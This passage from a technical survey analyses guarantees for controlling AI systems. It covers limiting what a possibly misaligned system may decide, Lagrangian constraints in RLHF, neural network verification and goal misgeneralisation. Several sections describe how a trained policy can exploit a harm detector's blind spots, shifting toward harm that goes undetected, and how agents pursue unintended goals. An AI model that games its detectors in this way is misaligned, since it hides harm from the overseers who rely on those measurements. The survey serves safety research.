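Designers can also use the worst-case objective to decide what to ask people. In the traffic environment, the worst-case objective for the max-min policy was a weighted sum of features with nearly all its weight on headway, the distance between vehicles, so designers could first ask people how much headway matters. Liu and colleagues propose using their method this way but have not tested it. Such questions can rule out objectives already in the set, but they cannot add a feature that the designers never considered.

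### Limiting what the system can decide

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, consider designers who do not know whether an AI system shares their objective and do not try to find out. In their model, the system decides who receives a treatment that is worth 1 to each person it helps and −1 to each person it harms. The designers know what share of each group the treatment helps. They fix the share of each group that the system must treat and limit how informative the system's data about individuals can be.

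Suppose a treatment helps 40% of a group and harms the rest. Helping a person is worth 1, harming a person is worth −1, and treating nobody is worth 0. A system with perfect information that must treat 40% of the group produces 0.40 per member if it is aligned, and −0.40 if it is misaligned and treats only people whom the treatment harms. Now suppose the data can identify people who are certain to benefit, but can never show that a person's chance of benefiting is below 20%. If the system must treat 25% of the group, the best case is 0.25 per member. In the worst case, everyone it treats has a 20% chance of benefiting, which is worth −0.6 per person treated, or −0.15 per member. Limiting the data and the share treated in this way reduces the possible loss by 62.5% but the possible gain by only 37.5%.

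Fudenberg and Liang prove that the best restrictions on information are generally asymmetric. When a treatment is unlikely to help, designers should never limit information about who will benefit, but they may limit information about who will be harmed. When it is likely to help, the reverse holds.

In this model, designers who care only about the worst case give the system no influence. The paper therefore uses a weighted sum of the best and worst cases. With a weight of 60% on the worst case, the unrestricted system in the example is worth −0.08 and the restricted one is worth 0.01, so the designers would use only the restricted one. As they put less weight on the worst case, they rely on the system in more groups, beginning with those where the treatment helps about half the people.

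To use these controls, designers must know the success rate in each group, enforce the treatment rate and limit the system's information. A hospital may be able to do all three for a single treatment decision. This is harder with a coding agent, which can search for more information and has more than two possible actions.

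## What does duality guarantee when part of the intention is written as constraints?

Designers can also measure each thing they want separately, then optimise one measure and set limits on the others, instead of combining them all into one score. For example, they might train a chatbot to be as helpful as possible, provided that at most 2% of its responses are harmful. They then don't need to decide in advance how much helpfulness is worth one harmful response.

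Let ℓ(π) be the loss that training minimises, here a measure of unhelpfulness, and let v(π) be the violation, the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit. A policy is feasible if v(π) ≤ 0. The Lagrangian combines the two:

L(π, λ) = ℓ(π) + λ v(π)

The multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets how much each unit of violation adds to the Lagrangian L. For each λ, let g(λ) be the lowest value of L that any available policy reaches. A feasible policy has a violation of zero or less, so its Lagrangian is never above its loss, and g(λ) is therefore never above the lowest feasible loss. This is weak duality, and it holds without further assumptions. The dual problem is to maximize g(λ) over λ ≥ 0, and the duality gap is the lowest feasible loss minus that maximum. The formulas for divergence budgets in an earlier section came from dual problems with no gap.

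### An example with three options

Suppose the designers can choose between three chatbots, and measure violation in percentage points above the 2% limit.

| Option | Harmful responses | Loss | Violation | L at λ = 0.25 | L at λ = 0.5 | L at λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 0 | +1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 1% | 1 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 2% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

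The best feasible option is C, with a loss of 0.8. The minimum of the Lagrangian is 0.25 at the outer two values of λ and peaks at 0.5 when λ = 0.5, so the duality gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. No value of λ makes C the option with the lowest Lagrangian, so a developer who trains with a fixed penalty for harm will never get C.

Randomising between A and B closes the gap, because a system that uses A half the time and B the other half has an average loss of 0.5 and an average violation of zero.

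The effect of randomizing depends on when the random choice happens. If the developer flips a coin once and deploys the result, there is a 50% chance that every user gets a chatbot with 3% harmful responses. If the system flips a coin for each prompt, the long-run rate is 2%, but half the prompts still go to A. That may be acceptable if the limit concerns the total number of harmful responses, but it is not if the designers wanted the limit to hold for each kind of prompt.

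### Policies that act at random

A reinforcement learning policy can randomise its actions at every step. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that this is enough to remove the duality gap if rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof uses the fact that the problem is convex in the policy's occupancy measure, although it is not convex in the policy's action probabilities. Any mixture of two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of a third policy, so there is no need to choose between the two policies at random.

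A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly. Suppose that for any policy, some setting of the network matches its action probabilities in every state, with absolute differences that sum to at most ε. If values are averages per step, the dual value for the network is within

(B₀ + B × sum of multipliers) × ε/(1 − γ)

of the best value for all policies. Here γ is the discount factor, B₀ and B limit the size of the rewards in the objective and the constraints, and the multipliers are those for slightly tighter limits. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the multipliers sum to 2 and ε = 0.001, this loss is at most 0.03 for γ = 0.9 and 0.3 for γ = 0.99. (The paper states the bound for total discounted reward, which requires a further factor of 1/(1 − γ).)

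Paternain and colleagues tested the theory on an agent that had to reach a goal across one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the constraint required the agent to avoid with 99% probability. When they computed the best route exactly for each weight on the constraint, the duality gap effectively vanished. With a single policy-gradient step per weight, it shrank more slowly. When they made the policy coarser by making it treat groups of neighbouring squares alike, the gap grew, and the agent with the coarsest policy failed to learn the task. They also caution that many networks used in practice output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action, so they cannot approximate every policy.

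The theorem also assumes that the environment's transition probabilities are fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a problem in which a transition probability can lie anywhere between two limits and the goal is the best worst-case outcome. This problem has a positive duality gap, which disappears when the two limits coincide. Uncertainty about rewards alone does not cause this difficulty, because the worst-case return is then a minimum of linear functions of the same occupancy measure, and such a minimum is concave.

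### Models that do not randomise

*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) bounds the gap for models that give one fixed output for each input, such as image classifiers. It starts with an idealised problem and adds the errors of a real one.

The idealised problem allows all functions in a large class. Suppose two of them have the losses and violations of A and B. If no single input has positive probability, the inputs can be split into two parts so that using the first function on one part and the second on the other gives the average of their losses and the average of their violations. The combined function achieves the same result as the coin, without randomness. This is why the idealised problem has no duality gap even if its losses are non-convex. The theorem requires a finite set of labels, continuously distributed inputs for each label,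 a class that contains such combined functions, and a function that satisfies the constraints strictly. Text prompts are discrete, so they meet the condition on inputs only approximately, when each prompt is rare.

A finite network adds a parametrisation gap. Let ν be the largest average error with which the network approximates any function in the idealised class, and suppose that changing a model's output by some amount changes each loss by at most M times as much. The gap is then at most (1 + sum of multipliers) × Mν. Replacing true averages with sample averages adds a statistical gap. If every sample average is within ζ of its true average for all models at once, the combined bound is

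|best constrained loss − dual value from samples| ≤ (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ),

where Δ is the largest sum of optimal multipliers in the problems that the proof compares. If losses lie between 0 and B and some model satisfies each limit with a margin of ξ + Mν, then Δ is at most B/ξ, provided that some model also satisfies the sampled limits with a margin of ξ.

For example, suppose that B = M = 1, ν = 0.01, there is one constraint, and the margin is 0.26, so Δ is at most 4. Suppose the network's VC dimension, the largest number of examples it can label in every possible way, is 10. With 100,000 samples for each average, ζ is about 0.036 at an overall confidence of 95%, so the dual value is within 5 × 0.046 = 0.23 of the best constrained loss. If the VC dimension is a million instead, the formula gives a ζ of about 11, and the bound is vacuous. A useful bound for large networks therefore requires a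 different estimate of ζ.

Imposing the constraints directly on the sample can make the learner reject a model that satisfies the true constraints. Chamon and colleagues construct a problem with two candidate models, where the better one meets its limits with no slack. Sampling noise almost always makes that model appear to break one of them, however large the sample, so the constrained learner picks the other model, which doubles the loss from 1/16 to 1/8. A small tolerance would readmit the better model, but in other problems a tolerance can also admit models that break the true limits.

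### A good dual value does not guarantee a feasible model

Developers usually solve the dual problem by repeating three steps:

1. Train the model to minimise its loss plus λ times its violation.
2. Measure the violation.
3. Add η times the violation to λ, where η is a step size, but do not let λ fall below zero.

In the three-option example with η = 0.2, the multiplier rises from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 while training selects A. It then alternates between 0.4 and 0.6, and the selected model switches between B and A. The multiplier stays within 0.1 of its optimum, 0.5, but a developer who stops at an arbitrary step may get A, which breaks the limit, or B, which is less helpful than C. Finding a good model from a good multiplier is called primal recovery.

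Chamon and colleagues prove that choosing at random among the models from all the steps gives a nearly optimal average loss and nearly satisfies the constraints on average. But the developer would have to store every model. The model from any single step may violate the constraints, and Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) show in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* that this happens in practice. In a task with several fairness constraints, the model violated at least one of them on 85% of the steps they plotted.

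Elenter and colleagues also prove that a single model can be nearly feasible. The slope of the dual function g at a given Lagrange multiplier is the violation of the model that minimises the Lagrangian there. In the three-option example, the slope jumps from +1 to −1 at λ = 0.5, so a tiny change in the multiplier switches the model from A to B. They rule out such a kink in the idealised problem by assuming that the curvature of its dual function lies between two positive constants, μ and β, along the line between the optimal multipliers of the idealised and real problems. The upper limit ensures that similar multipliers give similar violations, and the lower limit ensures that a multiplier with a nearly optimal dual value is close to the optimal multiplier.

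Under this assumption, the violations of any model that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal price differ from those of the best idealised function by at most

(1 + √(β/μ)) × √(2βMν(1 + sum of multipliers)).

With β = 1, μ = 0.25, M = 1 and one multiplier equal to 1, the difference is at most 0.06 for ν = 0.0001 and 0.6 for ν = 0.01. The bound is proportional to the square root of ν, so making the bound ten times smaller requires an approximation a hundred times better. The curvature limits follow if the losses are smooth and convex in the model's outputs, the main loss is strongly convex, and the constraints are not redundant at the optimum. The result does not account for sampling error.

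One experiment tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, and required predictions to change little when a person's recorded gender or race changed. The final model had accuracy and constraint violations similar to those from choosing randomly among the stored models. Increasing the network's capacity reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten.

For a language model, a KL penalty provides some of the required curvature. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which sets thresholds for responses at inference time, notes that a strongly convex objective with linear constraints has a single optimal policy. Suppose a policy chooses among A, B and C, and the base policy gives each a probability of one third. If we add 0.2 times the KL divergence to the loss, the optimal Lagrange multiplier is still 0.5, but the Lagrangian now has a single minimiser.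 This policy chooses A and B 45% of the time each and C 10%. Its average violation is zero, so primal recovery succeeds, but it still uses the option with 3% harmful responses for nearly half the prompts.

### Constraints at every point

*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) requires a constraint to hold for every input, except a set with probability zero, rather than only on average. Each training example has its own multiplier, which is large when relaxing that example's constraint would reduce the loss a lot relative to how often such examples occur. If no optimal multiplier exceeds γ (here a cap, not the discount factor), the dual value computed from samples is within 2ζ₀ + γζ of the true dual value, where ζ₀ and ζ are the sampling errors for the objective and the constraint.

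Without a limit on the multipliers, the learner's loss can approach the correct value very slowly as the sample grows. In one of their examples, a number θ must not exceed any possible value of a random variable x between 0 and 1, and the learner minimises (θ − 1)². The correct answer is θ = 0, with a loss of 1, but the learner sets θ to the smallest x in its sample. If x is uniform, 1,000 samples typically give a loss within about 0.002 of the correct one. If small values are much rarer, with x falling below t with probability e^(1 − 1/t), the difference is about 0.24 with 1,000 samples and still about 0.13 with a million.

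Boero and colleagues therefore suggest capping the multipliers at γ. This is equivalent to letting the model violate individual constraints for a penalty of γ per unit of violation, which tends to concentrate violations on a few examples. Even without a cap, the guarantee for new data is only that the constraint holds with high probability. A coding model could satisfy a constraint on every training task and still violate it on a rare kind of task that the sample missed.

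Primal recovery is also less certain here. For non-convex models, they prove that at least one minimiser of the sample Lagrangian is nearly optimal and nearly feasible, but others may not be. The bound includes a slackness term, which developers can calculate after training. It is the average over the examples of each multiplier times the amount by which the model stays below its limit. In the three-option example, B stays 1 below its limit with a multiplier of 0.5, so its slackness is 0.5. By weak duality, its loss is at most 0.5 above the best feasible loss. The actual difference is 0.2.

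In their experiment, they trained a classifier to predict whether a workflow of several AI agents would solve a programming task from one of two benchmarks, HumanEval or MBPP. HumanEval supplied far fewer training examples than MBPP, and these received larger multipliers. The table shows relative changes from ordinary training on the average loss to the version with multipliers capped at 1.

| Benchmark | Change in loss | Change in accuracy |
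|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | −11.2% | +10.0% |
| MBPP | +41.1% | −0.7% |

The loss on MBPP rose much more than its accuracy fell, because most of the increase came from examples that the classifier still got right, but with less confidence. Without the cap, nearly every test example had a loss below 1.5, so the classifier gave the correct answer a probability of at least 22%. The constraints therefore reduced the worst errors but did not prevent wrong predictions.

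### Constraints in RLHF

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) were early to use constraints against over-optimisation in a language model. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy was METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference reply. The other scored whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. An average of other measures of text quality and diversity stood in for the intended objective. As training raised either proxy alone, this average first rose and then fell. They call the proxy's value at that peak a proxy point.

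Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the results for both proxies together, and its maximum was not at the proxy points found for each proxy separately. The runs they plotted covered METEOR scores of only about 0.18 to 0.23 and intent scores of about 0.44 to 0.50, so a target a few hundredths too high could lie beyond the peak.

They then used the proxy points as constraints. In one version, training minimises the KL divergence from the base policy while holding each proxy at its target. If a proxy is below its target, its multiplier rises and training gives it more weight. If it is above, the multiplier falls and can become negative, so training pushes the score back down. Another version requires each proxy only to reach its target. Its multipliers cannot be negative, so a proxy can exceed its target if optimising the other also raises it. They report that constraints improved evaluation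 performance.

Constraining a proxy's average score lets developers specify the score at which to stop, instead of searching for the KL coefficient that produces it. Suppose there is one proxy, and its scores under the base policy are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The smallest KL divergence that gives an average score of s is s²/2, and the multiplier is s, the rate at which this divergence rises with the target. For s = 1.5, the divergence is 1.125. Ordinary RLHF with a KL coefficient of 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67 gives exactly the same policy, so the constraint doesn't make a better policy available. With several proxies, specifying target scores also replaces a search over the proxies' weights.

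The information that prevents over-optimisation comes from the target, and Moskovitz and colleagues needed their substitute for the intended objective to find that target. They either compared the results of several training runs or adjusted the targets during a single run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses their method as a baseline, applying it to a single reward model based on a language model. It finds the target by training without a KL penalty and comparing the results with a gold reward model.

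*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trains directly on preference comparisons while limiting a separate quantity. Its bounds on suboptimality and constraint violation approach zero if the comparisons cover the relevant responses well and the numbers of comparisons, samples of the limited quantity, and updates to the Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the constraint) all grow. One error term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of updates, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many. In the experiments, one version kept the multiplier fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and another started from the model trained with a multiplier of 2 and adjusted the multiplier from there. The paper describes the fixed-multiplier version as already state of the art, so its practical results do not depend on solving the dual problem.

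### When the constraint is itself a proxy

Duality theorems compare a policy with the best policy that satisfies the constraints as written. If the constraint relies on a harm detector, a policy can satisfy it exactly and still cause more harm than the designers intended to allow. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), for example, the constraints are minimum scores from reward models trained on human comparisons. These scores have no natural zero, so a minimum of 0.5 has no fixed meaning until people judge the responses that score 0.5.

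Optimisation can also exploit a detector's mistakes. The penalty is λ per unit of harm that the detector finds and zero for harm that it misses, so a large λ favours undetected harm over detected harm. The chi-squared bound from the earlier section limits this effect. Suppose harmful responses that the detector misses make up 0.1% of the base policy's output. A policy with a χ² of 1 can produce them at most 0.1% + √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 3.3% of the time. Together with a 2% limit on detected harm, this allows up to 5.3% harmful responses. Bounding total harm therefore requires a limit on movement away from the base policy as well as a limit on detected harm.

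Separate constraints still have an advantage over a single score, because each constraint's multiplier measures how quickly the loss falls as its limit is relaxed. If the system in the first example can randomise, relaxing the limit by 0.1 percentage points lets it use A 55% of the time and reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.45, which exactly matches the multiplier of 0.5 per percentage point. A detector that undercounts harm by 0.1 percentage points would let the policy reduce its loss by the same amount. Developers can therefore decide which detectors to check first by comparing the product of each constraint's multiplier and its plausible measurement error.

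A multiplier of zero is harder to interpret. It usually means that the policy stays within the limit without any pressure, but the policy may instead have shifted to harm that the detector misses. In an image-classification experiment, Chamon and colleagues limited the loss on deliberately altered images. The multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. They then attacked the finished classifier and found it considerably more robust than one with ordinary training, whose accuracy fell from 85.4% to below 15% when an attacker changed pixels by 1% of their range. This test showed that the low final multiplier was harmless. From the multiplier alone, they could not have ruled out that the model had learned to defeat the detector.

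Multipliers for individual examples could help find faulty constraints. If a unit test requires a typo from the original code, no sensible patch passes it, and its multiplier will keep rising during training. A developer who inspects the tasks with the largest multipliers would find such tests alongside tasks that are merely difficult. This inspection would miss a test that accepts bad patches, because the model satisfies it easily and its multiplier stays near zero.

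## Which guarantees survive non-convex training?

Many of the results so far concern a policy that exactly maximises some objective. Developers train neural networks by gradient steps, which do not show whether better parameters exist. They would if the loss were convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A convex loss exceeds its minimum by at most the length of the gradient times the distance to the best parameters, so if the gradient has length 0.001 and the distance is at most 10, the loss is within 0.01 of its minimum.

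A network's loss is usually not convex in its parameters. Suppose a network outputs ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and the correct output is 1 for both x = 1 and x = −1. The weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both fit perfectly, but their midpoint (0, 0) has a mean squared error of 1. If both weights start at 0.2, both units output 0 for x = −1, and training ends with both weights at 0.5 and an error of 0.5. The gradient is zero there, as it is at the two perfect settings.

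### How hard training can be

Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with n binary inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights fit a given set of examples. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

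The proof turns another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training problem. In set splitting, one must divide some items into two parts so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one part. The training problem has these examples:

1. The input with all zeros is positive.
2. For each item, the input with a single 1 in that item's position is negative.
3. For each listed subset, the input with 1s in the positions of all its items is positive.

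Each hidden node corresponds to a plane that divides the inputs. Suppose the positive examples all lie on the same side of both planes, and each negative example lies beyond at least one. Items beyond the first plane form one part, and the rest form the other. If a listed subset fell entirely within one part, the same plane would also cut off the subset's positive example, which contradicts the assumption. Six further examples rule out other ways for the output node to combine the hidden nodes.

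The theorem concerns the worst case. For any training algorithm, some sets of examples are hard, but they may look nothing like real data. Blum and Rivest also point out that a different network or encoding of the inputs may make a hard problem easy. For example, training is NP-complete for a version of their network that can combine its hidden nodes by exclusive or. But if that network can fit the examples, so can a single threshold node that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, and linear programming can find its weights in polynomial time.

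Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen showed in 2020 that ReLU networks with one hidden layer and the usual penalty on large weights also have an exact convex counterpart. Each hidden unit is active on some subset of the training examples, and its output is linear in its weights as long as that subset stays fixed. The convex problem assigns separate weights to every possible subset and constrains those weights to produce that subset. If the network has enough hidden units, both problems have the same minimum. The number of subsets limits the method because it grows quickly with dimension. For 100 examples in general position and units without a constant term, there are 200 subsets in two dimensions and about four trillion in ten.

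In practice, large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. If the loss cannot be negative, its value is an upper bound on its distance from the minimum, so a training loss of 0.01 is at most 0.01 above the minimum. Similarly, a coding model that passes the tests on 98% of its training tasks is within 0.02 of the best possible pass rate on those tasks. At a pass rate of 60%, the gap could be as large as 0.40, because nobody knows how many of the remaining tasks a better policy could solve. A reward-model score with no upper bound does not limit the gap in this way.

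### Bounds for every policy and bounds for the best one

If a proxy's errors are at most ε, a policy that maximises the proxy exactly has regret of at most 2ε, as shown earlier. If the trained policy falls short of the best proxy value by δ (κ in the earlier proof), the limit becomes 2ε + δ. With ε = 0.03, the limit is 0.06 for an exact maximiser and 0.46 if the developer knows only that δ is at most 0.40.

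Other results do not assume that training succeeded.

| Earlier result | Policies it covers | For a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the average error from KL or χ² | Every policy | Unchanged, given the network's actual divergence |
| Guaranteed improvement for a proxy with correlation r | Every policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does | Unchanged, given its proxy gain and χ² |
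| Regret of at most 2ε | The policy with the highest proxy value | At most 2ε + δ |
| Regret of at most 2u(π*) under pessimism | The policy with the highest pessimistic score | At most 2u(π*) + δ, with δ measured on that score |
| No output more than e^(B/β) times as likely as before | The exact optimum under a KL penalty β | No fixed limit |

For example, suppose r = 0.9 and the trained policy has a proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations and a χ² of 4. The guaranteed improvement in intended reward is (1.5 − √(0.19 × 4))/0.9 ≈ 0.70 standard deviations. This guarantee holds even if training got stuck and a better policy exists.

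The measurements must still describe the policy in use. If developers review 400 patches from each of 20 checkpoints and then choose the best checkpoint, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality rises from 0.068 to 0.091, because it has to hold for all 20 checkpoints at once. Deployment can also change the conditions under which the measurements were made. Maier and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change what its users do.

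The bottom row of the table shows how much a small δ can matter. If π_β is the optimal policy under a KL penalty β, then for any other policy π,

shortfall in the penalised objective = β × KL(π‖π_β).

In the earlier clipping example, with a reward range of 3 and β = 0.5, a fault that occurs in one in a million of the base policy's outputs could occur in at most 0.04% of the optimal policy's outputs. A policy that scores 0.05 below the optimum on the penalised objective has a KL divergence of 0.1 from the optimal policy, so its fault rate could be as high as about 3%. If developers know only that the trained policy does at least as well as the base policy on the penalised objective, its KL divergence from the base policy is at most 3/0.5 = 6, and its fault rate could reach 48%.

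Developers can sometimes estimate this δ. The optimal penalised value is β ln E_π₀[e^(R̃/β)], which depends only on the base policy's outputs. In the example, about 10,000 outputs for a prompt give a standard error of at most 0.05. With β = 0.1, the same precision could require 10¹³ outputs, because very rare high scores can dominate the average.

Similarly, the Lagrangian dual value is a lower limit on the best feasible loss only if training finds the true minimum of the Lagrangian. In the earlier example with three chatbots, a multiplier of 2 gives option A a Lagrangian of 2 and option B a Lagrangian of −1. A developer whose training is stuck at A would conclude that no feasible chatbot has a loss below 2, although C has a loss of 0.8. This error is in addition to the parametrisation gap and the difficulty of primal recovery.

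### When the search for the worst case fails

Worst-case training has two optimisation problems. The designers look for a good policy, and an adversary looks for the objective or input on which that policy does worst. If the adversary uses gradient steps, it may miss the worst case, so the harm it finds is real but only a lower bound on the maximum harm.

Suppose the harm from an input x between −1 and 1 is ReLU(x) + 2ReLU(−x). A gradient search for the greatest harm that starts at x = 0.2 moves to x = 1, where the harm is 1. The maximum is 2, at x = −1. If the designers allow a harm of up to 1.5, the system exceeds the limit, but the search doesn't detect it. Starting from several points would solve the problem here, but an image has thousands of input values, and no number of starting points rules out a more harmful input.

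Liu and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their max-min method, because a formula gives the worst reward for any policy. For other problems, a verifier can compute an upper bound by replacing the network with something simpler that is never less harmful. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the two main methods:

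- **Interval bound propagation** tracks the range of each unit separately. In the example, both ReLU terms lie between 0 and 1, so the harm is at most 1 + 2 = 3.
- **Linear relaxation**, used by a method called CROWN, replaces each ReLU by straight lines above and below it. If the input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). In the example, the harm is at most (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x) = 1.5 − 0.5x, which cannot exceed 2.

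Linear relaxation is tighter because it accounts for both terms depending on the same x. It is exact here but can be loose in deep networks.

The line below a ReLU gives a valid bound with any slope between 0 and 1, so a verifier can use gradient steps to choose the slopes. If these steps get stuck, the bound is looser than necessary but still valid. The same applies to Lagrange multipliers in the dual of a relaxation. By weak duality, every non-negative multiplier gives a valid bound as long as the verifier solves the remaining, simpler problem exactly.

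When a bound is too loose to settle the question, a complete verifier splits the problem into cases, such as x < 0 and x ≥ 0, and bounds each one. This procedure, called branch and bound, eventually gives a definite answer, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of units. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, with proving that robustness verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

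The proof uses a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical clauses can all be true at once, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". For a clause such as "a or b or c", the unit ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 when all three variables are 0 and 0 when at least one is 1. Other units detect values strictly between 0 and 1. Some input therefore makes all these outputs zero exactly when the clauses can all be true.

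### What verifiers can certify

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. A typical task is to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The people who proposed the problems chose the networks, properties and time limits, and sometimes removed problems that were too easy, so this 94% is not a success rate for arbitrary questions.

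*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition's largest network had 138 million parameters, the same as the previous year's. The number of inputs that can vary also matters, and a 68-million-parameter image generator used in both years had only five such inputs. The benchmark for vision transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as language models, had networks of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Networks whose safety properties had to hold across a range of states, instead of near one example, had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

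Memory is one reason for these limits. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the work between two processors, which halved peak memory use but loosened the bounds. With six layers, some bounds were off by more than 700. Another method kept the bounds identical and cut peak memory use by 34% to 39% on wide networks. Savings of this size are too small to make verification feasible for models with billions of parameters, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still describes fundamental challenges for certifying language models.

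Developers can make a network easier to verify by including an upper bound on the worst-case loss in the training objective. The bound holds for every parameter setting, so it holds for whatever network training produces. The table gives results for four networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

| Largest change to a pixel, as a share of its range | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
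|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

For the standard network at 8/255, the true worst-case accuracy lies between 35.49% and 36.83%. The certificate is therefore tight, and most of the 22-point drop from ordinary accuracy comes from images that an attacker can alter to cause a mistake. For the wide network at 2/255, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%, and the unresolved images took over 16 days of computing time.

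Verifiers can also contain errors. When tools disagree in the competition, the one claiming a violation must produce a counterexample, but a false proof goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. Some benchmarks therefore include violations that gradient searches struggle to find. The 2026 results record one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and none for Vibecheck, which came second. Vibecheck's developers created it over two months with the AI system Claude Code.

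A certificate also covers only the property as written. One benchmark concerns networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers generated variations of each sentence, used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing those lists. A verifier can prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. A rephrasing that the designers did not generate may fall outside the box, so the box is a proxy for all sentences with the same meaning.

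### Equal training scores, different behaviour

Two networks can have the same training score but behave differently on new inputs. Training is then underspecified, meaning that the data and objective do not determine which behaviour results. A better optimiser does not help if both networks already have the highest score. Maier and colleagues argue that far more predictors fit any finite sample than are optimal in the world at large.

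Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a policy remains capable in new situations but behaves as if it had a different goal. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward was correct in every training level, so the failure did not come from a flawed proxy objective.

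*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses such failures mathematically. In one of its environments, a mouse in a maze earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is elsewhere in a share α of training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If training guarantees only an average reward within ε of the best possible, it may produce this policy when α ≤ ε.

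For example, suppose α and ε are both 0.01, and going to the corner loses 0.8 whenever the cheese is elsewhere. The policy is only 0.008 below the best training value. If the cheese is always elsewhere after deployment, the policy loses 0.8. In general, an average regret of ε allows a regret of up to ε/α on levels that make up a share α of training.

Their alternative is minimax regret training, in which an adversary chooses the levels that maximise the policy's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible result. In their model the policy observes the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level and the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore under any later distribution of the same levels. Minimising the maximum regret is better here than maximising the lowest value, because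 a maze with unreachable cheese gives every policy a value of zero. An adversary that minimises value could choose that maze forever, but one that maximises regret has no reason to choose it, because every policy's regret there is also zero.

The guarantee requires the adversary to find the worst levels, or nearly the worst. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid environments, varying α from one in 100,000 to 10%. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels succeeded only once α reached about 10% in two environments and about 1% in the third. (They report that in CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels had been enough.) When the cheese was elsewhere in 1% of levels, every regret-based method they tried produced an agent that found it. The strongest method, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible reward in each, succeeded at every positive α they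 tested.

In the hardest environment, the agent collects keys to open chests, and training levels usually have many chests and few keys. Ordinary training did better here than the same level-editing method when that method had to estimate the best possible reward, which it did using the highest reward the agent had ever achieved in a level. The agent rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimated regret was too low and the adversary overlooked those levels. A gradient search that underestimates the worst case has the same problem.

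The method also assumes that the reward is correct in rare levels. If the reward is a flawed proxy R̃, the theorem bounds regret only under R̃. A coding model could then have almost no regret on every possible task's tests and still write patches that maintainers reject.

### Does falling short of the objective matter?

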